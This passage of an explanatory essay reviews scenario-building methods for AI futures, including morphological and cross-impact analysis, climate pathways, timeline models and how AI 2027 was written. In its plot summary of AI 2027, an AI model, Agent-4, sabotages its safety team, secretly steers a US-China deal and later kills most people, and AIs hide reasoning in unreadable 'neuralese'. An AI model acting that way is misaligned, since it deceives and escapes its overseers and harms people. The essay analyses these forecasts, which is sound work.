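| Outside firms that use the best systems | Few | About half | Nearly all |
| Rules in force | Voluntary promises | A licence for every user | An enforced ban on systems that work alone for over a month |

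Taking one value from each row gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. The four parameters form six pairs, each with nine pairs of values, so the regulator's group makes 54 judgements. Developers cannot keep the best systems in-house while nearly all outside firms use them. Ruling out that pair of values removes nine combinations, because the other two parameters can each take any of three values. The enforced ban also excludes systems that work alone for a year. That pair appears in nine combinations too, but one has already been removed, so 64 remain. The group may also judge that no government could license every user of a model that anyone can download, which would leave 55.

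Checking 54 pairs saves little work over reading 81 combinations, but the saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with four values each produce more than a million combinations but only 720 pairs. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports that the pairwise check can typically remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations.

Ritchey distinguishes logical contradictions from empirical constraints, which are pairs that analysts consider highly improbable or implausible. The in-house systems that everyone uses are a logical contradiction, whereas the unenforceable licence is an empirical judgement and could turn out wrong. He also allows normative constraints, which exclude pairs based on someone's values or aims, but says analysts should use them carefully and label them clearly. Without the labels, readers could mistake a future that the analysts disliked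 or thought unlikely for an impossible one.

### Probabilities that cannot go together

Many conflicts are matters of degree. More compute makes advanced AI more likely without guaranteeing it, and a yes-or-no check cannot express that. Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward programmed the first cross-impact analysis at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1968. According to the Millennium Project's *Futures Research Methodology*, the program took events in random order, determined whether each one happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the events it affected. Coefficients from −10 to +10 expressed the size of each effect. The program repeated this process many times to show how events tended to turn out.

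In a common later version of cross-impact analysis, experts estimate the probability of each event and the probability of one event given another. Let A be the event that AI systems complete year-long research projects by 2031, and B the event that the leading developers' compute grows tenfold by 2029. Suppose an expert gives A a probability of 0.4, B a probability of 0.5, and A a probability of 0.9 if B happens. Each number sounds reasonable separately, but they are inconsistent because they imply that A and B both happen with probability 0.45, which is higher than the probability of A alone.

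The probability that both events happen is P(A given B) × P(B). Both cannot happen more often than A happens, so

P(A given B) × P(B) ≤ P(A), and therefore P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B).

The limit here is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The expert's 0.9 would make the probability of both events 0.45, which is impossible because A's total probability is only 0.4. Even an estimate of exactly 0.8 implies that A never happens without B. If the expert thinks a new algorithm could produce A without the extra compute, the estimate must be below 0.8 or P(A) must be above 0.4.

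Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out requirements that a set of probability estimates must meet and expressed misgivings about how practitioners were using the method. They also gave bounds on the probability that several events all occur, or that none do, and suggested using these bounds instead of the method's random runs.

### Scenarios that hold themselves in place

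Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balances, a version of cross-impact analysis without probabilities, in 2001 and described it in detail in 2006. Experts rate how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. The analyst then checks whether every state in a scenario has at least as much support from the rest of the scenario as any alternative state of the same factor would. In the matrix below, which uses made-up numbers, each row shows how a state influences progress and control.

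| Source of influence | Progress: fast | Progress: slow | Control: concentrated | Control: dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips plentiful | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Chips scarce | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Progress fast | | | +2 | −2 |
| Progress slow | | | −2 | +2 |
| Control concentrated | +1 | −1 | | |
| Control dispersed | −1 | +1 | | |

Nothing in the matrix affects the supply of chips, so chips can be either plentiful or scarce. An analyst might start with plentiful chips, slow progress and dispersed control. Fast progress gets +2 from plentiful chips and −1 from dispersed control, for a total of +1, while slow progress totals −1, so the analyst changes progress to fast. Concentrated control then gets −1 from plentiful chips and +2 from fast progress, for a total of +1, while dispersed control totals −1, so the analyst changes control to concentrated. Fast progress now totals +3 and concentrated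 control +1, each higher than its alternative, so the scenario is consistent. Of the eight possible scenarios, the only other consistent one has scarce chips, slow progress and dispersed control.

In symbols, zⱼ is the state that a scenario gives to factor j, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the influence of state k of factor i on state l of factor j. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor j and every alternative state l,

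Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l).

Correcting states one round at a time can lead back to an earlier scenario, so analysts repeat the search from every starting scenario or test all scenarios directly. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) uses the example of five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 scenarios, but only two are consistent. In both, two people who never influence each other directly hold the same opinion, which would be hard to see from the separate judgements about influence.

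"Consistent" has a stronger meaning in cross-impact analysis than in morphological analysis. A world of fast progress and dispersed control fails the cross-impact test because the influences in the matrix would push control towards concentration, but that world could exist for a year or two while this happened. A regulator would still have to deal with it, so failing the test is not enough reason to drop a scenario about a transition.

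### Three applications to AI

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), from the US National Intelligence University, was an early attempt to apply morphological analysis to advanced AI. It divided the subject into 14 dimensions, such as speed of takeoff, race dynamics and international governance, with 47 possible conditions between them and 15,116,544 combinations. The team surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and people from online AI safety forums, and got 79 responses on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much impact it would have. The team suggests that fewer people answered the impact questions because they required more speculation.

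The team averaged the ratings for pairs of conditions, kept 1,120 pairs, and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into four groups with similar scores, each of which became a scenario. In Balancing Act, countries turn inward and advanced AI takes more than forty years. In Accelerating Change, technology giants gain power faster than institutions can adapt. In Shadow Intelligent Networks, general ability emerges from many communicating systems. In Emergence, an arms race leads to a fast takeoff outside the West within twenty years. Emergence was the least likely of the four and had the greatest impact.

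The numbers support little more than a ranking. Respondents gave AGI a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, and the team gave the pair the average, 0.53. This cannot be the probability of both occurring, which could be at most 0.51, the lower of the two. The ratings for when advanced AI would arrive were 42% for under 20 years, 66% for 20 to 40 years and 43% for over 40 years. These periods are mutually exclusive, yet the ratings add up to 151%. Respondents rated each condition separately, as instructed, and were not asked whether any two could coexist.

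The clustering does not fill that gap, because it groups conditions with similar ratings, whether or not one would lead to the other. Accelerating Change, for example, combines intense competition with good safety standards, which Kilian and colleagues call a less intuitive combination. They say they wanted to map plausible futures rather than predict one, and their study had respondents consider far more factors than a two-by-two grid would. But it also shows that a large number of combinations provides little evidence of consistency if experts never judge the pairs.

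For its 2025 scenarios, CFG turned nine parameters into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 combinations. Its staff went through pairs and triplets of answers, discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical stories. CFG excluded a US-China arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic. It also left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse because it thought policymakers had more to learn from misuse, although it did not consider the combination unlikely. CFG explains this choice, but an official who looks only at the finished set could conclude that powerful open-weight models always lead to large-scale misuse.

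*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses panels of AI-simulated experts to supply the judgements for a cross-impact balance analysis of scenarios from 2025 to 2050. It adds random shocks to the influence scores to see which scenarios remain consistent when the world departs from the panel's judgements. This tests how robust the scenarios are to errors in the matrix, but it cannot show that the simulated experts understood the subject.

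### What the checks miss

Three assumptions can conflict even if every two of them are compatible. CFG defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and a narrow American lead as the best American developer being less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Suppose a scenario assumes both, and also that the leading developer is American. Any two of these assumptions can be true together. There can be a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead if the front-runner is Chinese, an American developer can be a clear front-runner if it is far ahead of China, and an American developer can lead by a few months without being a clear front-runner. But the three assumptions cannot all be true, and checking them in pairs would not reveal the conflict.

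CFG came close to catching this because it looked at triplets. It ruled out a clear front-runner together with an American lead of less than a year, unless there was a treaty to coordinate development. But if the United States being behind counts as a lead of less than a year, this rule also excludes a Chinese front-runner, which is a consistent scenario that European policymakers might well want to consider. Checking every triplet would not have been practical either, because nine yes-or-no parameters have 672 triplets of answers, more than the 512 full combinations.

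Probabilities can also be consistent for every pair of events but inconsistent for the whole set. Suppose that three events each have a probability of 0.5 and that no two of them can happen together. Any two of them can meet these conditions, since one could happen exactly when the other does not, but all three cannot, because their probabilities add up to 1.5 and the total for mutually exclusive events cannot exceed 1.

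Weimer-Jehle replies with a mathematical proof that cross-impact balances can exactly reproduce any problem with a finite number of states, even though the method adds up influences between pairs. A three-way conflict may need an auxiliary factor, such as one that records whether two conditions hold at once and then acts on the third. In morphological analysis, the analyst can do something similar by merging two parameters into one. The proof answers the objection that pairwise methods cannot represent such conflicts, but the analyst still has to notice the conflict before adding the factor.

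Critics of cross-impact analysis have also argued that expert judgements are too soft a basis for complicated calculations. Weimer-Jehle responds that cross-impact balances use only addition and comparison, so anyone can follow how a judgement affects the result. It also doesn't matter if an expert habitually uses larger numbers, provided that the same expert judges every influence on a given factor, because multiplying all those influences by the same positive number doesn't change the result.

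Disagreement about substance does matter. Suppose an expert thinks that the pace of progress has no effect on who controls AI, and sets the four entries for that effect in the regulator's matrix to zero. The two consistent scenarios now pair plentiful chips and fast progress with dispersed control, and scarce chips and slow progress with concentrated control. Both have reversed on control, the question that most affects the regulator's plans. Events since 2023 have already cast doubt on the British experts' view that high capability goes with controlled access. With the matrix, a planner can at least see which judgement caused the reversal and test both versions. In a finished narrative, the same assumption might never appear as a separate claim.

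Averaging ratings can hide disagreement among respondents. Kilian and colleagues found that beginners' ratings varied widely, while those of more experienced respondents stayed closer to the mean. The team attributes the narrower spread to experience. That may be right, but experienced respondents might also agree because they have read the same arguments, which could be mistaken.

Neither morphological analysis nor cross-impact balances check the order of events. Abdelwahed and colleagues object that both produce an end state without showing how the world reached it. A story could end in a consistent 2031 even if a company in it trains a system in 2028 on chips from a factory that opens in 2029. The researchers' own program generates scenarios as sequences of events and applies its rules to every step. In their simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, a cartel must stay united while its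 embargo is in force, so any story in which the embargo continues after a split fails.

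## Stories tied to numerical models

Neither morphological analysis nor cross-impact balances produces quantities. A regulator could learn from them that fast progress and concentrated control go together, but not how much electricity that world would use or what people in it would earn. Environmental researchers faced this problem early, because climate models need emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide as input. They developed a procedure in which they use a story and a numerical model to correct each other.

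### Story and simulation

Joseph Alcamo of the University of Kassel named the procedure "story and simulation" and described it for the European Environment Agency in *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments* (2001). A panel drafts the stories. Modellers turn statements in the stories into numbers, such as a rate of population growth, and run their models. The panel compares the results with the stories and revises whatever doesn't fit, and the modellers run the models again.

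In *The SAS Approach* (2008), Alcamo describes how a panel of 17 people, including himself, used the approach for the World Water Vision, a set of scenarios for the world's fresh water in 2025. Some panellists wanted only stories, because the public could follow them and they could include many points of view. Others argued that engineers would expect figures, and that a model could check whether the assumed growth in population and income fitted the water use described in the stories. The panel used both stories and a model, and went through the whole cycle twice.

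Turning a story into numbers takes a good deal of judgement. In *Methodology for Developing the MA Scenarios*, Alcamo, van Vuuren and colleagues (2005) explain how they did it for the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international study of ecosystems and human well-being up to 2050. They took "high" mortality in a story to mean the top 20% of the range in probabilistic population projections, and they gave the story with the most intensive farming the fastest improvement in crop yields and the largest expansion of irrigation. One model then calculated food production and trade, and a second calculated the land this would take and the change in climate. The second model's estimates of yields on poorer land and in a warmer climate went back into the first. A third model compared the water needed for irrigation with the water available.

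The stories did not require 20% rather than 10%, and another team could have chosen differently. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, likewise calls storylines subjective and open to other, equally plausible interpretations. Alcamo adds that exact numbers give a false sense of knowledge. A reader who sees 22 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide for the year 2100 may think that somebody knows the figure. Revision also takes time. The ecosystem team wanted several rounds between stories and models but managed only one.

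### Five pathways and a grid of warming levels

Climate researchers have taken the approach furthest. Their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five stories about the world up to 2100, which Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2017) describe in *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications*. The stories differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to live with a changed climate. Both are easy in the first pathway, Sustainability, moderately hard in the second, and hard in the third, Regional Rivalry. In the fourth, Inequality, cutting emissions is easy but poor societies struggle to adapt. In the fifth, Fossil-fueled Development, rich societies adapt easily but depend on coal, oil and gas.

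In the Regional Rivalry narrative, nationalism revives, countries focus on their own security, and "investments in education and technological development decline." The decline in education affects population because women with less schooling tend to have more children. *Projecting 1 km-grid population distributions from 2020 to 2100 globally* lists the settings for this pathway as high fertility, high mortality and low migration. Demographers put such settings into a model that tracks each country's population by age, sex and level of education. The projected population in 2100 is 12.6 billion, compared with about 7 billion in the Sustainability pathway.

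Integrated assessment models, which simulate energy, land and emissions together, then take this projection of 12.6 billion people as an input, along with low farm productivity and weak environmental protection. In the simulations, cropland and pasture spread and forests shrink. A reader who doubts the forest loss can trace it back to the population figure, the fertility setting and the sentence about education, and dispute the step that seems wrong.

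The five basic versions assume no new climate policy. To study policy, researchers combine each pathway with a target for radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. Riahi and colleagues used targets of 2.6, 3.4, 4.5 and 6.0, the lowest of which corresponds to roughly 2°C of warming. Some combinations had no results because many models could not reach 2.6 from the pathways where cutting emissions is hard. Where models did reach it, the carbon price required differed by a factor of about three between pathways. Both findings would have been hard to guess from the stories alone.

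Six teams ran their own models on the same figures for population and economic output, and produced 105 scenarios in total. If two models give different results for the same pathway, the difference must come from the models or from how their teams read the story. Differences between pathways within a single model come from the inputs. For each pathway, the researchers recommend one model's version, called the marker, for general use, though they warn that it isn't a median. Everything is in a public database.

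The spread between models can still mislead. All six teams modelled Sustainability but only three modelled Inequality, so a narrow range for Inequality may just mean that fewer teams modelled it. Each pathway also has a single population projection, so an error in it would affect every model of that pathway. In *Internal consistency of demographic assumptions in the shared socioeconomic pathways*, Jiang (2014) found the projections mostly but not entirely consistent with research on how population, schooling and income affect one another.

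In Fossil-fueled Development, the fifth pathway, average income approaches $140,000 a year by 2100 (in 2005 dollars) and emissions rise steeply, yet the warming does no damage to the economy. Riahi and colleagues left climate damage out of all the pathways so that other researchers could use them as a reference for estimating it, but this makes the fifth too optimistic as a description of a possible world.

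The framework is still changing. Van Vuuren (2026) describes a new set of scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, with high, medium and low levels of climate change. According to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the integrated assessment modellers' own consortium (IAMC), the new set's highest emissions are lower than before, after a long dispute about whether the old top scenario was ever realistic.

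AI scenario sets have little of this infrastructure. The British government's capability score of 3 summarises a story, and no modeller could run it in a model. There is no agreed table of inputs, such as compute growth or chip prices, for several teams to feed into separate models, and no common archive for their results.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews several numerical models of AI progress, including Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which gave 2040 for AGI when he built it and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034. A third model is in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The dates refer to different milestones and rest on different inputs, and the first two models share a method. Without a common set of inputs, nobody can tell how much the dates'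 apparent agreement supports the forecasts.

### Wages on the way to AGI

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh came closer to the climate researchers' practice in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They define AGI as the ability to perform every task humans can. In their model, work consists of tasks that vary in complexity, and technology automates the simple ones first. Machines and people can both do an automated task, but only people can do the rest.

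What happens to wages depends on a race between automation and the accumulation of machines. A stripped-down version shows why. Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of machines and L the amount of labour, and suppose that tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of one half). As long as machines are plentiful enough for people to do only the unautomated tasks,

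output Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L), and the wage w = ((1 − a) × Y / L)².

The table uses made-up quantities, with L fixed at 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Machines (K) | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 1.71 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 3 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 3 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 6 | 6.40 | 2.56 |
| 100% | 6 | 7.00 | 1.00 |

Automation first raises wages, because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. If automation continues while the stock of machines stays at 3, people crowd into too few tasks and the wage falls back to 1. Doubling the stock prevents this fall. But once every task is automated, a worker's labor is worth exactly as much as that of the machine that could replace her, and adding machines no longer raises the wage.

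Korinek and Suh build their scenarios by changing one assumption, how complex human tasks can get. In the business-as-usual scenario, there is no upper limit, so automation never finishes and wages keep rising. In the other two main scenarios, there is a limit, which technology reaches in twenty years in one and five in the other. Output then grows much faster, and wages eventually collapse. They also consider how wages could rise again if AI speeds up innovation itself, or fall further if something that nobody can manufacture, such as land, becomes scarce.

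The model assumes that AGI arrives in five or twenty years, so it provides no evidence about when AGI will arrive. It does show that rapid automation and steadily rising wages can occur together only if investment is very fast or there is some work that machines never learn to do, so a writer who wants both in a story has to specify which condition holds.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, also tries to calculate the dates. Its December 2025 model is built around effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency, so that a tenfold gain in either counts the same. As AI takes over research, software improves faster, so effective compute grows faster and the next systems are better at research. The project divides this process into three stages.

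| Stage | Ends when | What mostly determines its length |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | AI can replace a leading project's entire coding staff (Automated Coder) | The trend in time horizons; the horizon that full automation requires; growth of compute and staff |
| Automating research judgement, or "taste" | AI makes all human researchers obsolete (Superhuman AI Researcher) | How far faster coding speeds up research when compute for experiments is short; how good AI's judgement already is, and how fast it improves |
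| Takeoff | AI far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Whether judgement improves faster than new ideas get harder to find |

Research taste is the ability to choose research directions and experiments well and learn from the results. It matters so much in the third stage because even a project with unlimited programmers has a limited supply of chips for running experiments, and better judgement lets it learn more from each experiment.

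The model for AI 2027, published in April 2025, treated takeoff more simply. Once AI had taken over research, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case of the December version, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if only judgement improves. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take a little over three years at the 0.7 ratio and about 26 years at the 1.2 ratio. The actual difference is smaller, because the December model also lets compute grow, and doublings still get faster in 38% of its simulations.

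The date for a superhuman coder, the earlier version's main milestone, also moved, from January 2027 in the April model to December 2031 in the December model, using median settings and the same kind of accelerating trend. Most of the change came from repairing the model, and relatively little from new evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model's builders had unknowingly assumed that software progress never gets harder, so that doubling research speed would double the rate of progress forever. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before full automation. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for another year, the need for compute to run experiments for another, and revised parameters for the last.

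### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist titotal attacked the April model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was the model's "superexponential" option, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take only 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total, after which the horizon is infinite.

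On such a curve, the starting point hardly affects the arrival date. If full automation of coding is 15 doublings away, it arrives after about 40 months. If today's systems were a thousand times worse, putting it 25 doublings away, it would arrive after about 46 months. With ordinary exponential growth, the same difference would add more than four years. titotal objected that the choice of curve therefore largely determined the forecast, and that METR's measurements did not support that choice over other curves that fitted about as well and led to very different dates. Another objection was that the model's assumptions about AI speeding up research did not fit the past when run backwards.

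Eli Lifland, who had led the modelling, accepted some of these points and made corrections, but defended the superexponential option. The AI Futures Project still justifies it the same way, arguing that some future AI will outperform humans at tasks of every length and so have an infinite time horizon, which a curve that doubles at a steady rate can never reach.

That is a fair argument for some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or that the figure is 10%, and the forecast date depends on both. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one moves the arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, notes that the faster trend seen since 2024 would bring it back to 2030. METR, whose data the model uses, found in February 2026 that changing only the parameter for how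 quickly doublings get easier could move the date from 2028 to 2049. On this point, titotal's criticism also applies to the December version.

The team has since accepted part of it. In 2026 it added two other ways to estimate the date and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. It would take 44 months if present uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound. It would take 13 months if present uplift were 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. This range of two and a half years is still wide, but it is much narrower than twenty-one years. The doubling time is also uncertain, which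 widens the range.

Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on uplift, time horizons and revenue all gave about the same date. The agreement would be more impressive if different people had chosen the parameters for each estimate. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but concedes that it may have been biased towards its existing views.

### When the story comes first

AI 2027 was less closely tied to these models than many readers assumed when they took it to be the models' output. According to a history Kokotajlo later reconstructed with Lifland's help, the team first set AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median at the time. He based it on arguments about scaling up the training of AI agents and a very crude early version of one of the timelines models. The team then developed the story and the supporting research in parallel for months. Later modelling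 and new evidence pushed his median to 2028. The team considered delaying the story's events by a year but decided against it because rewriting would have taken a long time and changed little of substance. By then 2027 was his mode, the single most likely year, and the team noted in a footnote that his median had moved.

Other parts of the story were tied more closely to the models. The compute forecast was used directly in the scenario, and the takeoff model influenced which milestones the story used and how much faster research became at each. The security forecast was used partly to check whether the theft of an AI model in the plot was believable. Kokotajlo rejected the suggestion that the models had no meaningful influence, and said the team would have rewritten the story if the models had made 2027 look implausible.

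Alcamo's procedure also starts with the story, so writing the story first is not a defect in itself. In that procedure, however, authors are supposed to revise the story in light of the numbers. The ecosystem team did this once, but the AI 2027 team left its text unchanged when its central date moved. That decision was reasonable, because a year's difference was well within the date's uncertainty, but it means that the timelines model gave the published date little support beyond Kokotajlo's judgement.

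The models have been more useful for finding mistakes. The team could find the assumption that research never gets harder, and estimate its effect, because it was written into an equation. In a story, readers would have seen only a run of breakthroughs at a believable pace. The models still depend on judgement. The AI Futures Project says many of its parameters are intuitive guesses, and in December 2025 Lifland moved his own model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for errors nobody had found yet.

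## How month-by-month narratives such as AI 2027 are written

The AI Futures Project's models estimate dates for a handful of milestones. AI 2027, the group's narrative forecast, also includes presidents, spies and protesters, which the models leave out.

A narrative forecast can read just like one scenario from a set. In one of CFG's stories, funding for giant data centres gets harder to find, and an EU company almost catches up with the American and Chinese leaders before the end of the year. CFG offered this only as a possibility, but the AI Futures Project's stated goal for *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy, so a wrong detail counts against the forecast.

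Critics have called AI 2027 science fiction. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 interview on jasmi.news, that most fiction writers want to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. He had seen people confuse the two at a workshop on stories about the future of AI, where some participants wrote timelines that began in the present, as he did, while others wrote about a character's day in 2035 with her AI husband. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which grew out of that workshop, makes a sharper distinction, saying that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, but reality "proceeds from past to future." This distinction depends on how the writer worked, so readers cannot check it against the finished text and have to rely on the writer's account of the process.

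The team was more confident in some parts of its "best guess" than in others. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team chose what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing, government involvement and whether the AIs would share human goals. On smaller questions, it forced itself to pick something. He recalls giving the particular goals of the story's AIs a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. The blogger Scott Alexander, who joined the team as a volunteer, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the timeline as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning faster than most of the futures he expected.

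A writer also cannot simply choose the most likely development each month. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. It probably won't happen in any one month, so a writer who follows that rule never includes it. Yet it has about a 60% chance of happening at least once in the thirty months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 (1 − 0.97³⁰). With several such events, a story written this way would be far calmer than any real period is likely to be. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few, though each one it added would have given critics another improbable event to mock.

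### What happens in AI 2027

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, from mid-2025. Its AI agents begin as unreliable assistants, but by early 2026 they speed up its progress on algorithms by 50%. China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, and in February 2027 it steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. A month later Agent-3 codes better than any human engineer, and each advance in AI begins to speed up the next. By September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and it has goals of its own. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times, and a committee of managers and officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while China is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, as Lifland summarised it for Filan,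 they keep using it. By December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The United States and China then make a deal that secretly serves their AIs, robots build an economy that can run without people, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of AI, which turns out to share human goals, and people stay in control.

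### How the team wrote it

Lifland wrote a first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team worked through one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started over. Starting over is useful because a problem in the scenario's 2027 may come from a choice the writers made about 2026. But the writers began the next draft with one ending already in mind, so they were not working as purely from past to future as the method suggests.

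For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, the AIs in the story speed up AI research, so progress outpaces those trends, and the AI Futures Project warns that its uncertainty grows sharply from there. Within a year, the story's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

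When the AI Futures Project's draft of AI 2027 reached the year 2027, the team paused to run tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies or AI systems. They considered turning one game directly into the scenario, but took only ideas from the games. The main page of AI 2027 lists about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people, whereas the project's *About Us* page lists more than a dozen exercises behind the scenario, over 30 run in all, and hundreds of reviewers. The largest round of comments came in December 2024, when more than 100 people annotated a draft. These figures don't measure how much the games or the comments changed the text.

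The scenario's political events had the least support. The first draft required a guess about who would win the 2024 presidential election, which the team avoided by publishing after the vote. An early draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law. When the bill failed, the team rewrote the story to have no meaningful regulation. For the 2028 election, the team asked contacts in Washington, found that nobody knew, and made Vice President Vance the winner. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that readers shouldn't read much into the choice.

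The research supplements cover compute, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals of AI systems. The supplement on goals began when the writers, while drafting the story, had to decide what goals to give Agent-4 and had no idea. They listed the hypotheses they could think of and used the one they found most likely. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent forecasts on timelines, takeoff and revenue.

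Alexander then rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. The authors jokingly credit him with the fun parts. Lifland thinks the rewriting contributed a great deal to the scenario's success, which suggests that its large audience is poor evidence of the forecast's quality.

The authors wrote the race ending first, then returned to the committee's decision and wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely keep humans in control from there. The AI Futures Project found this harder because it was steering towards a good outcome from a difficult position. It was therefore writing backwards from the outcome, which is what Kokotajlo objects to in fiction, and the slowdown ending is better read as an account of what success would take than as a forecast. Lifland says the team considered the race ending more likely and added the other partly so that readers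 wouldn't overestimate the team's confidence in disaster. The authors also warned that neither ending was a recommendation. They saved recommendations for later work, such as the July 2026 sequel, which calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Sorting one passage

The "Late 2026" section of AI 2027 is short and comes just before guesswork replaces trends as the basis for the story. The table sorts some of the section's contents, including two figures from the panel beside the text.

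| Content of the passage | Kind | What a grader would need |
|---|---|---|
| The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | Gradable | A choice of index |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Gradable | A reliable crowd count |
| OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute | Gradable once translated | A rule for which real company counts as OpenBrain |
| OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than Agent-1 | Gradable once translated | The same rule, and two real models to compare |
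| AI takes some jobs and creates others | Too vague to grade | A number of jobs |
| People argue over whether AI is bigger than smartphones, or fire | Colour | Nothing, since no event could contradict it |
| Business gurus tell job seekers to learn AI | Colour | Nothing, since some guru always will |
| One company pulls ahead whenever its rivals catch up | Assumption | A measure of the lead, followed over several years |
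| Bureaucracy slows the Pentagon's use of AI | Assumption about a cause | Evidence of what would have happened without the bureaucracy |

The predictions that are easiest to grade matter least to the plot. The events of 2027 could unfold in much the same way after a flat year for shares or a protest of 500 people. But if no company pulled ahead, the theft, the committee's dilemma and the two-month gap with China would all need rewriting. A grader who gives every prediction equal weight could therefore give the story a high score even if its main assumption fails, or a low score even if it holds.

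AI 2027 marks some of the assumptions its story depends on. In the story, OpenBrain's AIs switch from reasoning in English to "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people cannot read. The authors acknowledge in a note that the AIs that first automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English. Their overseers could then spot bad intentions much more easily, and the authors write that the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic."

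Graders also need a dated copy of the story because its wording has changed. In the "Late 2026" passage of the first half, as reposted by a forum user named Manuel, the Pentagon quietly begins contracting with OpenBrain. In the version now on the website, it "quietly but significantly begins scaling up" its contracting. A small contract signed in 2025 would contradict the older wording but not the newer one.

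### The case for detail, and its price

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this level of detail exposes gaps in a view, forces the writer to consider how events interact, lets others grade the result, and invites rival stories. Most of these arguments already appear in Lifland's *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, which describes an event where participants wrote five-stage stories that ended in superintelligence.

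Writers discover gaps in their thinking when they try to make an abstract view concrete and cannot, or find that two of their views conflict. For example, the team tried for some time to write a version of the slowdown ending in which the world paused for longer than a few months, in case making AI safe took longer than that. They could not make the geopolitics seem realistic, and so learned how much their hopeful ending depended on luck. But such a failure may only reflect the limits of the writers' imagination. Kokotajlo admitted in 2021 that he had kept several developments he found implausible because he could think of nothing better and needed to move on.

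Forecasters find it harder to notice interactions between developments when they consider questions one at a time. In one of the team's exercises, a player proposed that very capable AIs design a reliable lie detector. Each government could then question the other's leaders every day about whether they were cheating on a treaty, so a treaty that had looked unenforceable became possible. The president also used the device to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The game doesn't show that anyone could build such a device, but a forecaster who estimated the probability of a treaty without considering lie detectors would have missed one way a treaty could come about.

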